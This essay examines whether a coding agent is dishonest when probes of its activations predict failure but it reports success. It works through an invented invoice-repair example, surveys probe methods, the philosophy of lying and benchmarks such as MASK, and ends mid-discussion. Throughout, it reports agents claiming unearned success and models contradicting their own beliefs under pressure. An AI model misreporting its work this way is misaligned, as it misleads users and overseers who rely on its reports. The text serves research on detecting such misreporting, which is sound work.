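# When a Language Model's Internal State Signals Failure but It Reports Success: Is That Dishonesty?

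## The gap between what a model encodes and what it reports

A language model working as an agent usually ends a task by telling the user how it went. Researchers who record the model's internal state during the task can often predict from it that the task has failed, sometimes even when the model reports success. Whether such a report is dishonest depends partly on what "dishonest" means, and partly on what the internal state represents and whether it affects the report.

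In an invented example used throughout, a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to fix a program that miscalculates invoices. Over fifty steps, the agent changes two functions and runs some of the tests, all of which pass. Its final message expresses no doubt: "I found the bug and fixed it. Everything works." Researchers have recorded the model's internal state during the run, and a small classifier that they trained on earlier runs uses this record to estimate a 70% chance that the repair has failed. The repair has in fact failed, because invoices that span two months are still wrong.

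The *failure signal* is the information inside the model from which the researchers can predict the failure. The *success report* is the agent's closing statement that it succeeded, and *the gap* is the two occurring together. The term doesn't imply that the agent is dishonest, because some success reports that come with a failure signal will be true. For example, a task with a 70% chance of failure still has a 30% chance of success.

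The question has become practical because people give agents long jobs and do not watch them. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected more than 22,000 runs of coding agents on real software projects. The median run took 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Few people who ask for a bug fix will read a log that long, so the final report is often all they see. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, describe how an agent can fail first at the task and then again in its report, as when a test runner crashes and the agent writes that the tests pass. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that almost always reported success, whatever the outcome.

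If agents could assess their own work reliably, people could send the doubtful results to a human reviewer and accept the rest automatically. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* and say it becomes dangerous when the assessments are poor. A failure signal that a model encodes but doesn't report seems to be exactly the information that people relying on these assessments lack.

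### Activations and probes

For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. The model uses the final version of this list to assign probabilities to possible next tokens. The intermediate numbers a model computes are its *activations*, and researchers most often study those in the residual stream because it carries information from one layer to the next. In the two models that Silva and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 2,048 entries at each token. The user doesn't see these entries, which are unlabeled and mix together the task, the conversation so far and whatever the model encodes about the code.

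A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property out of that mixture. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a tool for finding out what the layers of a neural network contain. To build one for the invented example, the researchers would collect many earlier runs of the same agent and save the activations at a chosen layer and a chosen moment, say the last token before the final message. They would then check each repair with tests that the agent did not control, and label the run 1 if the repair failed and 0 if it succeeded. The probe turns the saved activations h into a probability of failure p:

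p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The list w contains one weight for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. Adding the constant b gives a total, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5. In the example, the total was about 0.85, which gives 0.70.

Training the probe means choosing w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels. If p is the predicted probability of failure, the loss is −log p for a failed run and −log(1 − p) for a successful one. For a run that failed, a prediction of 0.7 therefore gives a loss of 0.36, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fitted a probe of this form to a model's solutions of 100 mathematics problems, with an extra penalty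 that keeps the weights small. The language model does not change at any point and does not receive the probe's output.

Two precautions are standard. Researchers test the probe on tasks that were absent from its training, because it might merely recognize the ones it has seen. They also train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. If that probe also does well, the result reflects the probe's flexibility rather than what the model encodes. Silva and colleagues found that their shuffled-label probe did no better than chance. Researchers also prefer linear probes because more powerful classifiers can more easily memorize their training data.

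Even with these precautions, a successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps, for separate purposes. The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the model uses that information for anything, including its final message.

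### What the scores mean

The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If three failed runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The best AUROC that Silva and colleagues obtained for whether the agent's current program passes its tests was also 0.83.

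AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would halve the probe's estimated chances of failure but leave AUROC at 0.83. So a high AUROC doesn't mean that the model fails in 70% of the cases where the probe gives a 70% chance of failure.

It also depends on which runs go into the comparison, and here a small calculation matters a good deal for the rest of the argument. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, take two repair tasks from the same software project, each of which one agent attempted ten times. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. Now imagine a predictor that never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs:

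- In 81 pairs the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs both runs come from the same task and tie. A tie counts as half, which adds 9.
- In the one remaining pair the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, and the predictor gets the order wrong.

The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the predictor has learned only which task is harder, not which attempts at a task failed.

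A probe could be in the same position. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success on mathematics and coding problems from activations recorded before the model had produced any output. Those activations can't reflect a mistake the model hasn't made yet, but they may well contain information about how hard the problem is for that model.

*Verbalized confidence* is the number or phrase a model produces when asked how sure it is, unlike the probe's number, which comes from outside the model's output. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to attach a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" to its answers to arithmetic questions. They wanted an alternative to token probabilities, which reflect uncertainty about wording as well as fact. When a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing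 gets a low probability, however certain the claim. The agent in the invented example reported "Everything works" without a verbalized confidence, and nobody asked for one. If asked directly, it might have answered "95%" or "60%".

A model's stated probabilities are *calibrated* if, at every value, they match how often its answers are right. For example, nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns 90% should be right. The same test applies to a probe that predicts failure, so about seven in ten of the runs it scores at 70% should fail.

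Calibration differs from the ability to tell failures from successes, which AUROC measures. GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, solved 35% of their 100 programming tasks. An agent that gave every repair a 35% chance of being correct would have been calibrated on that set but wouldn't have helped find the bad repairs. When a second agent running on the same model reviewed the finished repairs, it put their chance of being correct at 73% on average.

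A model can also be well calibrated without information about the individual case. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 using its average accuracy on each type of sum as the confidence label, so an easy multiplication could get a low label because most sums of its type were hard. A model can learn to express in words how hard a type of question is, just as a probe can learn to read this from activations.

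### Where post-training comes in

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on examples of good responses, shift it towards the responses that human raters or automatic graders prefer, and, for coding agents, reward it when its code compiles or passes tests.

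Both stages favor models that encode whether a program works. Silva and colleagues note that a network can predict the next line of a function more easily if it has learned what the code does, and that feedback from compilers and test suites also encourages this learning. But post-training also affects how confident the agent's closing message sounds and whether it lists what the agent did not check. A round of post-training can therefore change the failure signal, the success report, or the connection between them, and these changes may look alike from the outside.

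### Four readings of the example

Under the *deliberate misreporting* interpretation, the model represents that the repair has failed but reports success so that the user will believe it worked. This means the failure signal is available to the model when it writes the message.

On the *trained suppression* reading, post-training made the model express less doubt but left its internal failure signal unchanged, perhaps because graders preferred a confident ending over "I am not sure that this covers every case". On this reading, the model is not trying to mislead the current user.

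A third possibility is *missing access*, in which the process that produces the report does not use the failure signal. A probe fitted to thousands of labelled runs can detect the signal, but the process behind the report relies on other things, such as the last test output and how such reports normally end.

These three readings assume that the probe has found a state of the model about this failure. *Probe artefact* is the possibility that no such state exists. In that case, the probe detects something that accompanies failure across many runs, such as task difficulty, and outputs 70% because repairs like this one fail about that often. "Everything works" is still false, but it does not conflict with anything the researchers have measured about this particular repair.

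More than one of these readings can be true at once. If training for confident endings cut the link between the failure signal and the final message, trained suppression would describe how the gap arose and missing access would describe how it now works. A probe score can also have more than one cause. The difficulty of the invoice task might account for 50 of the 70 percentage points, and something about this run for the other 20. Even if the probe result is an artefact, the model may still be misreporting deliberately, because it may represent the failure in a form that this probe does not detect.

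The right interpretation may also differ between models, tasks, and runs of the same agent. Every test that the invoice agent ran had passed, so the evidence suggested that it had succeeded. If one test had failed before the agent wrote the same message, the failure would have been in the text that the model had just processed, and nobody would have needed a probe to find it. Even then, whether the message was a lie would depend on what lying requires. On most accounts, that includes believing that the statement is false.

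## What dishonesty requires: belief, assertion and intent

Most philosophers define lying by what the speaker believes, so a false statement isn't automatically a lie. In the traditional definition, as given in James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. By this definition, the invoice agent would have lied if it believed that its repair had failed and wrote "Everything works" to reassure the user, even if the repair had worked. If it believed that the repair had worked, it didn't lie, even if invoices that span two months are still wrong.

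Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Aquinas thought it did not, and according to *Lying and Deception* several philosophers have recently argued the same. For example, a witness who fears the defendant might testify that he saw nothing, although everyone in court has watched a video that shows the witness at the scene. He expects nobody to believe him, yet many people would say that he lied. If lying does not require an intention to deceive, any success report that the agent disbelieved would be a lie, whatever its purpose.

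Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think* quotes a more specific version by the philosopher Don Fallis, in which the speaker intends the hearer to believe the claim because the speaker has said it. People rely on an agent's final report in this way. The user in the example believes the invoices are right because the agent said so, without running the program.

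Deception has to produce a false belief, but it doesn't require a statement. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* starts from Mahon's definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this with true sentences. "All the tests I ran pass" would have been true if the agent had written it, but the user might have inferred that it ran all the tests. An earlier version of Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rules out lies by omission, because a lie requires the speaker to express something. On that account, leaving out the skipped tests can't be a lie, though it can deceive.

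These definitions treat belief as all or nothing, so they are hard to apply to a probe score of 70%. If the agent had a matching degree of belief, it would consider failure more likely than success, but many people wouldn't say it believed the repair had failed. It wouldn't believe the repair had worked either, so an unqualified "Everything works" would express confidence it lacked. The traditional definition might not count this as a lie, but a definition that only required the speaker not to believe the claim would.

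People also disagree about whether language models make assertions. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who hold that a model's text "is not grounded in communicative intent". If they are right, the agent asserts nothing, so it isn't lying on any of the four readings. However, the final message serves to report on the repair, and users act on it as they would on a colleague's report, which is a reason to hold it to the standards of assertion. The message is the same on all four readings, so whether it counts as an assertion can't help us choose between them.

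### Between a lie and an honest mistake

People also make false claims that are neither lies nor innocent mistakes. A contractor makes a *reckless assertion* if she suspects that a repair may have failed but, without checking, tells the customer that it worked. She doesn't believe her claim is false, but she knows she lacks good grounds for it. If the possibility of failure had never occurred to her, she would have been careless rather than reckless.

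In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while Frankfurt's speaker says whatever suits his purpose. An agent that ended every task with "Everything works" would fit this pattern, and the agent in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* that almost always reported success came close. But the pattern alone doesn't establish indifference. Frankfurt's speaker could attend to the truth and doesn't bother, whereas an agent may be unable to if its final message can't draw on the failure signal.

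In *self-deception*, a motive distorts the belief itself. The contractor wants the job to be over, so she avoids looking at the one invoice that would worry her and comes to believe that the repair worked. She is then sincere when she tells the customer that it did. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception requires an intention to mislead oneself or only a bias in handling evidence, and a bias is easier to attribute to a language model. If training had biased the agent's estimate in this way, the failure signal should have weakened, whereas on the trained suppression reading it stays as strong as before.

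In an *honest error*, the speaker believes what it says. Thormann gives the example of a model trained on internet forums where people claim that there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but the model represents the claim as true, just as it does the claim that Paris is the capital of France. When a user asks, it says that the emoji exists and links to a forum post. The user ends up with a false belief, but the model has reported what it took to be true. The invoice agent would also be making an honest error if it took the passing tests as proof that the repair worked.

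### How AI researchers define dishonesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the traditional definition into a test. They say a model lies when it makes a statement S that differs from its belief B, to make someone believe S. They find B by asking the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They find S by putting the model in a situation that rewards a false answer about the same fact, such as drafting a public statement. A second language model converts the answers to a standard form, and a program compares them. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers conclude that the model has no belief about the fact and so can't have lied. They don't count evasive answers as lies either.

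This procedure separates dishonesty from ignorance. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Among 27 models, the latest from early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to be less honest. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

Ren and colleagues designed their scenarios to create an intent to mislead, but did not check each answer for that intent. They assumed that when a model contradicts its own belief in such a scenario, it does so to mislead. As a partial check, they later took GPT-4o out of the scenario and asked whether its earlier answer had been a lie. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

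*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset and a narrower definition, under which a model lies if it is instructed to deceive and gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. Nobody instructed the invoice agent to deceive or put it under pressure. But researchers could copy the run just before the final message and ask the copies neutral questions, such as "Would you expect a hidden test to fail?" If the copies consistently predicted failure while the original wrote "Everything works", the report would contradict the agent's belief in the MASK sense. If they predicted success, the report would match the agent's belief, whatever the probe's score.

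Researchers also need to establish belief when they train models to lie as test cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many such models did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. Earlier results from lie detectors tested on these models are therefore hard to interpret.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, defines dishonesty by what a system internally assesses to be true. Where researchers can determine this, a system is dishonest if it states something it "believes" to be false, and incompetent if it states something false that it assesses as true. Where they can't tell what, if anything, the system assesses to be true, Tegmark and colleagues call honesty "operationally undefined".

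This definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers a report the system disbelieves even if the report isn't meant to mislead anyone. It also has no category for a false claim that the system judges neither true nor false, so it leaves out Frankfurt's indifferent speaker.

Thormann keeps both belief and intention but defines them loosely enough to apply to machines. In his terms, a *g-belief* that p and a *g-desire* for q (the g stands for "generalized") are states that jointly function to cause behavior that tends to bring about q if p is the case. "Function" means that the states exist because they have this effect, whether through design or training. The two must also vary independently, so that changing either one while the other stays the same can change the behavior. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it can g-believe that the room is at 17 degrees and g-desire a temperature of 20,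 and changing either number can change what the heating does.

On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if three things hold:

- Its behavior gives the person a false g-belief (or keeps them from a true one).
- The system itself g-believes the opposite.
- The behavior results from a g-desire that the person be wrong in this way, combined with a g-belief that the behavior will achieve it.

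The invoice agent would therefore need to represent something about the user's beliefs as well as about the repair.

Thormann contrasts this with behavioral definitions, which don't refer to the deceiver's belief-like or desire-like states. Christian Tarsney's definition, for example, counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people further from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. By that standard, a false and convincing "Everything works" is deceptive on all four readings, and so is the sincere answer about the seahorse emoji. That may be enough for someone who only wants to protect users, but a trainer can't use this definition to find out what has gone wrong inside the agent.

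### When an internal state counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes can read a model's beliefs from its activations. They rebuilt a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that classifies statements as true or false. On scientific facts it had not seen in training, the rebuilt probe was right 81 to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. They then negated the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in their negations.

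They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no true-or-false labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains the probe to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)})²

The part before the plus sign is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the part after the plus sign adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes made the total small but were only 50 to 57% accurate. Most had learned to detect which sentences contained a negation. A probe that gives every positive sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0 makes the total zero without any information about truth.

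Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and among those, truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to check online. Logical consistency doesn't isolate truth either, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1.

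Even an accurate probe might not express the model's view. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts stock prices well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle disagrees with those predictions. A probe can similarly reverse a signal by giving an activation a negative weight. One would learn what the uncle believes by looking at which stocks he buys.

This objection applies directly to the failure probe. The 70% is the probe's estimate, and the agent may not have one.

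Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. Some critics argue that a model can't have any because it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true might similarly help a model predict text, and whether models do keep track of it is largely an empirical question.

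In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote them for representations of truth in general, but the criteria also apply to a failure signal:

- *Accuracy* requires that what researchers decode is mostly right on questions where they expect the model to be right. A failure signal should be stronger in failed attempts than in successful attempts at the same task.
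- *Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together and survive rephrasing. If the agent represents that invoices spanning two months are wrong, it should also represent "Everything works" as false.
- *Uniformity* requires that the same way of decoding works across subjects. A probe trained on invoice repairs should also detect failed repairs to a website.
- *Use* requires that the model draws on the state as it would on a belief when it produces its output. An agent that believed its repair had failed would be more likely to run another test.

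It is difficult to test whether a model uses a signal as a belief, because beliefs affect behavior only in combination with goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more accurate beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive. If researchers artificially strengthened the failure signal, a truthful model should write a more cautious message, but a deceptive one might hide the problem more carefully. The signal could therefore still be a belief even if the report stays confident.

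*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied the criteria and found that large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. Probes trained on diverse data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, and pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. These results make it more plausible that models have belief-like states about what is true, but a model could have such states about other things and still have none about whether its latest repair failed.

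Role-play is a further complication. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer as characters who reject plain facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested did not reliably flag the resulting falsehoods. A probe's output may therefore depend partly on the role the model is playing, and a coding agent usually plays a competent engineer.

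One reply is that these requirements are too strict, and that a consistent state that guides action is enough for belief. Ren and colleagues take this approach. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when someone asks the way to the capital. Thormann also drops the uniformity requirement, because a state can guide behavior whether or not researchers have a general method for reading it. He also allows that g-beliefs can be systematically false if the error was useful in training, such as a g-belief that all of a user's ideas are brilliant.

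The reply seems right about uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein themselves describe as a pragmatic requirement. But this makes little difference here, because the failure signal would still have to guide the agent's behavior to count as a belief, and a probe score alone can't establish that it does.

### The four readings against the conditions

If the invoice agent is deliberately misreporting, it meets every condition of the traditional definition. Because the repair did fail, it also deceives the user if the user believes the message. But a failure signal alone can't establish that the misreporting is deliberate. Even a perfect probe for failure would not show whether the agent represents what the user will believe, or whether it aims to produce that belief.

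On the trained suppression reading, the agent doesn't intend to deceive, but it may disbelieve its own report. If the failure signal leads it to reopen a function or run another test, the signal is a good candidate for a belief that contradicts "Everything works." The report would then be dishonest under Tegmark and colleagues' definition, but it would not be strategic deception under Thormann's. Thormann compares trained responses of this kind to an opossum playing dead, which can fool a predator even if the opossum has no representation of what the predator believes.

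Whether the MASK test would classify the report as dishonest depends on how widely training suppressed the agent's doubt. If training suppressed it only in closing messages, copies of the agent would still express doubt when asked neutral questions, contradicting the report. If training suppressed it everywhere, the copies would also claim success, and the report would look like an honest mistake. Of the human cases, reckless assertion is the closest, although a reckless person can usually say something more careful.

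When access is missing, the disbelief condition usually fails. A signal that guides nothing isn't a belief by any of these standards. A signal that affects how the agent edits the code but not what it writes at the end is a harder case. The model as a whole then has a state that meets the use criterion to some degree, and its report conflicts with that state. Calling the report a lie still seems wrong. A typist whose fingers slow down after a mistake she hasn't noticed isn't lying when she says the page has no errors.

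If the probe result is an artefact, it is not evidence that the agent disbelieves its report. The report is an honest error if the agent represents the repair as successful. If the agent represents neither success nor failure, the report is closer to what Frankfurt describes as speech indifferent to the truth, though the agent has not chosen to ignore the truth.

On all four readings, the agent ran only some of the tests and then claimed that everything worked. The transcript alone shows that the agent's claim went beyond its evidence. It would be fair to call a human engineer careless for writing the same message, whatever she believed.

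### Can training make a system dishonest?

Some people might call the agent dishonest even if none of its reports is a lie. Suppose graders reward closing messages that sound successful and rarely check the repairs. Over many rounds, the agent develops a habit of reporting success because such reports convinced the graders. The habit then exists because it misleads people, much as the opossum's reflex of playing dead exists because it fools predators, and on this view that is enough to make the agent dishonest.

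Leonard Dung's definition, which Thormann discusses, supports part of this view. Dung counts a system as capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. A goal here is just something that helps observers explain or predict what the system does, so the system needs no internal plan.

But the view applies only if the messages themselves earned their reward by convincing graders of something false. Suppose instead that the graders prefer confident endings because they are short and clear, and would give the same rewards if they knew which repairs had failed. The agent learns the same habit, but nobody's false belief helped to produce it. Or suppose that the graders use a faulty test suite that passes broken repairs. The agent's false claims again earn rewards, but it may simply have learned the wrong idea of a working repair, like the model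 that learned about a seahorse emoji from forums.

When an agent reports success out of trained habit, "dishonest" describes the agent and its developers together better than it describes the agent alone. If a company gives its sales staff a false brochure and they believe it, the staff mislead customers but are not dishonest. The company is dishonest if it knows the brochure is false. The agent resembles the staff and its developers resemble the company, except that the developers may not know what they have been rewarding.

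The view draws attention to a real defect in the agent, whose errors systematically favor reassuring the user. But the same rewards could either teach an agent to conceal failures it represents or cut the link between the failure signal and the report. We therefore can't tell from the training history which reading is correct.

### What each reading predicts

The readings make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the comparison, the model or the situation. A controlled probe compares attempts at the same task, so that task difficulty can't explain the result. Researchers intervene on the signal by changing the activations just before the final message, for example by *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. In short honesty training, they briefly train the model on accurate reports, then test it on new tasks. Results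 may be mixed, since more than one reading can be true of the same agent.

| Test | Deliberate misreporting | Trained suppression | Missing access | Probe artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled probes | AUROC stays above 0.5 within a task | AUROC stays above 0.5 within a task | AUROC stays above 0.5 within a task | AUROC within a task falls to about 0.5 |
| Interventions on the signal | The report may change, but a stronger signal can lead to more concealment instead of more candor | The report changes little unless researchers also undo the suppression | The report does not change, though other behavior may | Any change reflects something else, such as apparent difficulty |
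| Training stages | False success reports become more common as training rewards claims that graders don't check | Earlier versions express more doubt, while the signal is about as strong before and after | Reports do not follow the signal at any stage, unless training cut an earlier link | The probe tracks task difficulty, or something similar, at every stage |
| Incentives and audience | False reports increase when they bring a benefit and decrease when the reader can check the work | The confident tone persists for all readers, even when it brings no benefit | Reports may vary with the prompt, but not with the signal | Reports may vary with the prompt, but the probe adds nothing about failure within a task |
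| Short honesty training | Reports improve quickly, but may get worse again when the agent expects no checks | Reports improve quickly, including on new kinds of task | The agent hedges more, but still can't tell which attempts failed | The agent hedges more on hard tasks, but the signal can't help it pick out failed attempts |

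## What probes of internal activations show

By 2023, researchers had found that a probe reading a language model's activations could often judge factual statements slightly better than the model itself, and some concluded that the models were lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion by sorting the individual disagreements between probe and model.

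They used two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and questions with two possible answers. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave each answer, and they trained a linear probe on the model's activations to pick the correct one. One question was whether Sting is a police officer. The model gave "yes" a high probability, while the probe chose "no". Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

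- *Confabulation*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give the wrong answer 95% while the probe gives the right one 55%.
- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this word, in quotation marks, because earlier studies had used it. They note that such a case is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.
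- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

The probe was more accurate than the model's answers on all three sets of questions, though sometimes only just:

| Questions | GPT2-XL, answers | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
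| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false factual claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, and they rarely disagreed confidently. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, along with many cases in which the probe was wrong. The models' answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, so the prompt may not have drawn out what the models could do. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and expected better prompts to change the CREAK results substantially.

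The probe also had an advantage unrelated to candor, because it had learned from labeled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe on SciQ and CREAK, though not on BoolQ. Combining the probe's probabilities with the original model's beat the probe alone in four of six cases. On SciQ, the combination raised GPT-J's score from 88.6% to 90.5%. Adding the model's answers should not have helped if they were a distorted copy of what the probe read.

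Neither model had gone through post-training, so trained suppression can't explain these disagreements. Both models were also judging facts about the world rather than their own work.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models, which judged whether candidate answers to planning problems were valid. A probe was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, which they call an "externalization failure", a term that implies the model reached the right judgment but failed to express it. But if the probe and the model made their mistakes independently, this would happen in about 33% of cases (0.66 × 0.50). This check is rough, because the averages cover several tasks and model sizes. Still, the 32% alone gives no reason to think that the models had the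 probe's answer and held it back.

### A probe for mistakes in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues used a probe to detect errors in models' own mathematics solutions from the activations at the last token. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on 200 new problems. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them.

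The score of 0.95 is for only one of the nine models that Yuan and colleagues tested. They report results on separate problems for four others, with scores from 0.72 to 0.85. For the remaining four, they give only cross-validated scores, from training the probe on four-fifths of 100 problems and testing it on the rest, five times over. The highest of these, 0.977, is for Qwen2.5-72B. But that model solved only 33% of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B solved 53%, so something other than mathematical ability may have decided many outcomes. One possibility is the 512-token limit that Yuan and colleagues list for step-by-step solutions. If the limit cut off many solutions before they reached an answer, a probe that reads the last token could score well by detecting the cutoff.

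The model's confidence ratings also help distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.67. The model tended to rate wrong solutions lower, but within a narrow range at the top of the scale. Yuan and colleagues call a solution "unfaithful" if the model rates it 4 or 5 while the probe gives it more than a 50% chance of being wrong, and 65% of wrong solutions met both conditions. Because the model rated nearly every solution highly, this figure mostly measures how often the probe flagged wrong solutions.

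### Is the information missing from the text?

To support the claim of concealment, Yuan and colleagues compared two predictors that used only the first step of a solution. A probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.787, and a classifier on the text reached 0.590. They call the difference of 0.197 the *concealment gap*.

The probe's score comes from 89 solutions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840. At the bottom of that range, the gap between the probe and the text classifier would be about 0.04, without accounting for uncertainty in the classifier's score. On the same 89 solutions, a probe that read the whole solution scored 0.800, not 0.95. Yuan and colleagues' statement that the first step captures 98% of the full performance is therefore true only of this small sample.

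The text classifier is also weak. It counts words and gives more weight to the unusual ones, so it can't check arithmetic like that in one of Yuan and colleagues' examples. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 liters of milk a day, and the question asks for a week's total. The model correctly found 260 liters a day, but it multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe put the chance of an error at 93%. Anyone who reads the solution can see the error, though Yuan and colleagues say that no surface cue reveals it.

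A better text classifier narrows the gap with probes considerably. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied finished solutions, rather than first steps, from two Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their text classifier combined eleven features, such as how often the model checked or retraced its work and where the final answer appeared. It reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, while the probe reached 0.81 on both models. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the activations contained some information that those features missed.

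The idea of a concealment gap also has a problem. A model's activations at any token follow entirely from its weights and the text so far, so anyone with a copy of the model could feed it the text and recover them. As Subhnil and colleagues point out, a probe on the activations therefore can't have more information than an ideal reader of the same text. A large gap means that the model has put the information in a form that a simple probe can use but a simple text classifier can't find, which doesn't show that the model has kept anything back.

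### Telling attempts at one problem apart

To check that their probe wasn't just detecting hard problems, Yuan and colleagues had four models attempt 50 problems five times each. They compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which left 13 to 24 usable problems per model. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between the average scores of the wrong and right solutions by the spread of the scores.

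They state that d ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, but their table lists 0.55, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.69. For a fifth model, trained for longer reasoning, d was −0.30 on 14 problems, meaning the probe rated the right solutions slightly worse than the wrong ones. That result could easily be due to chance.

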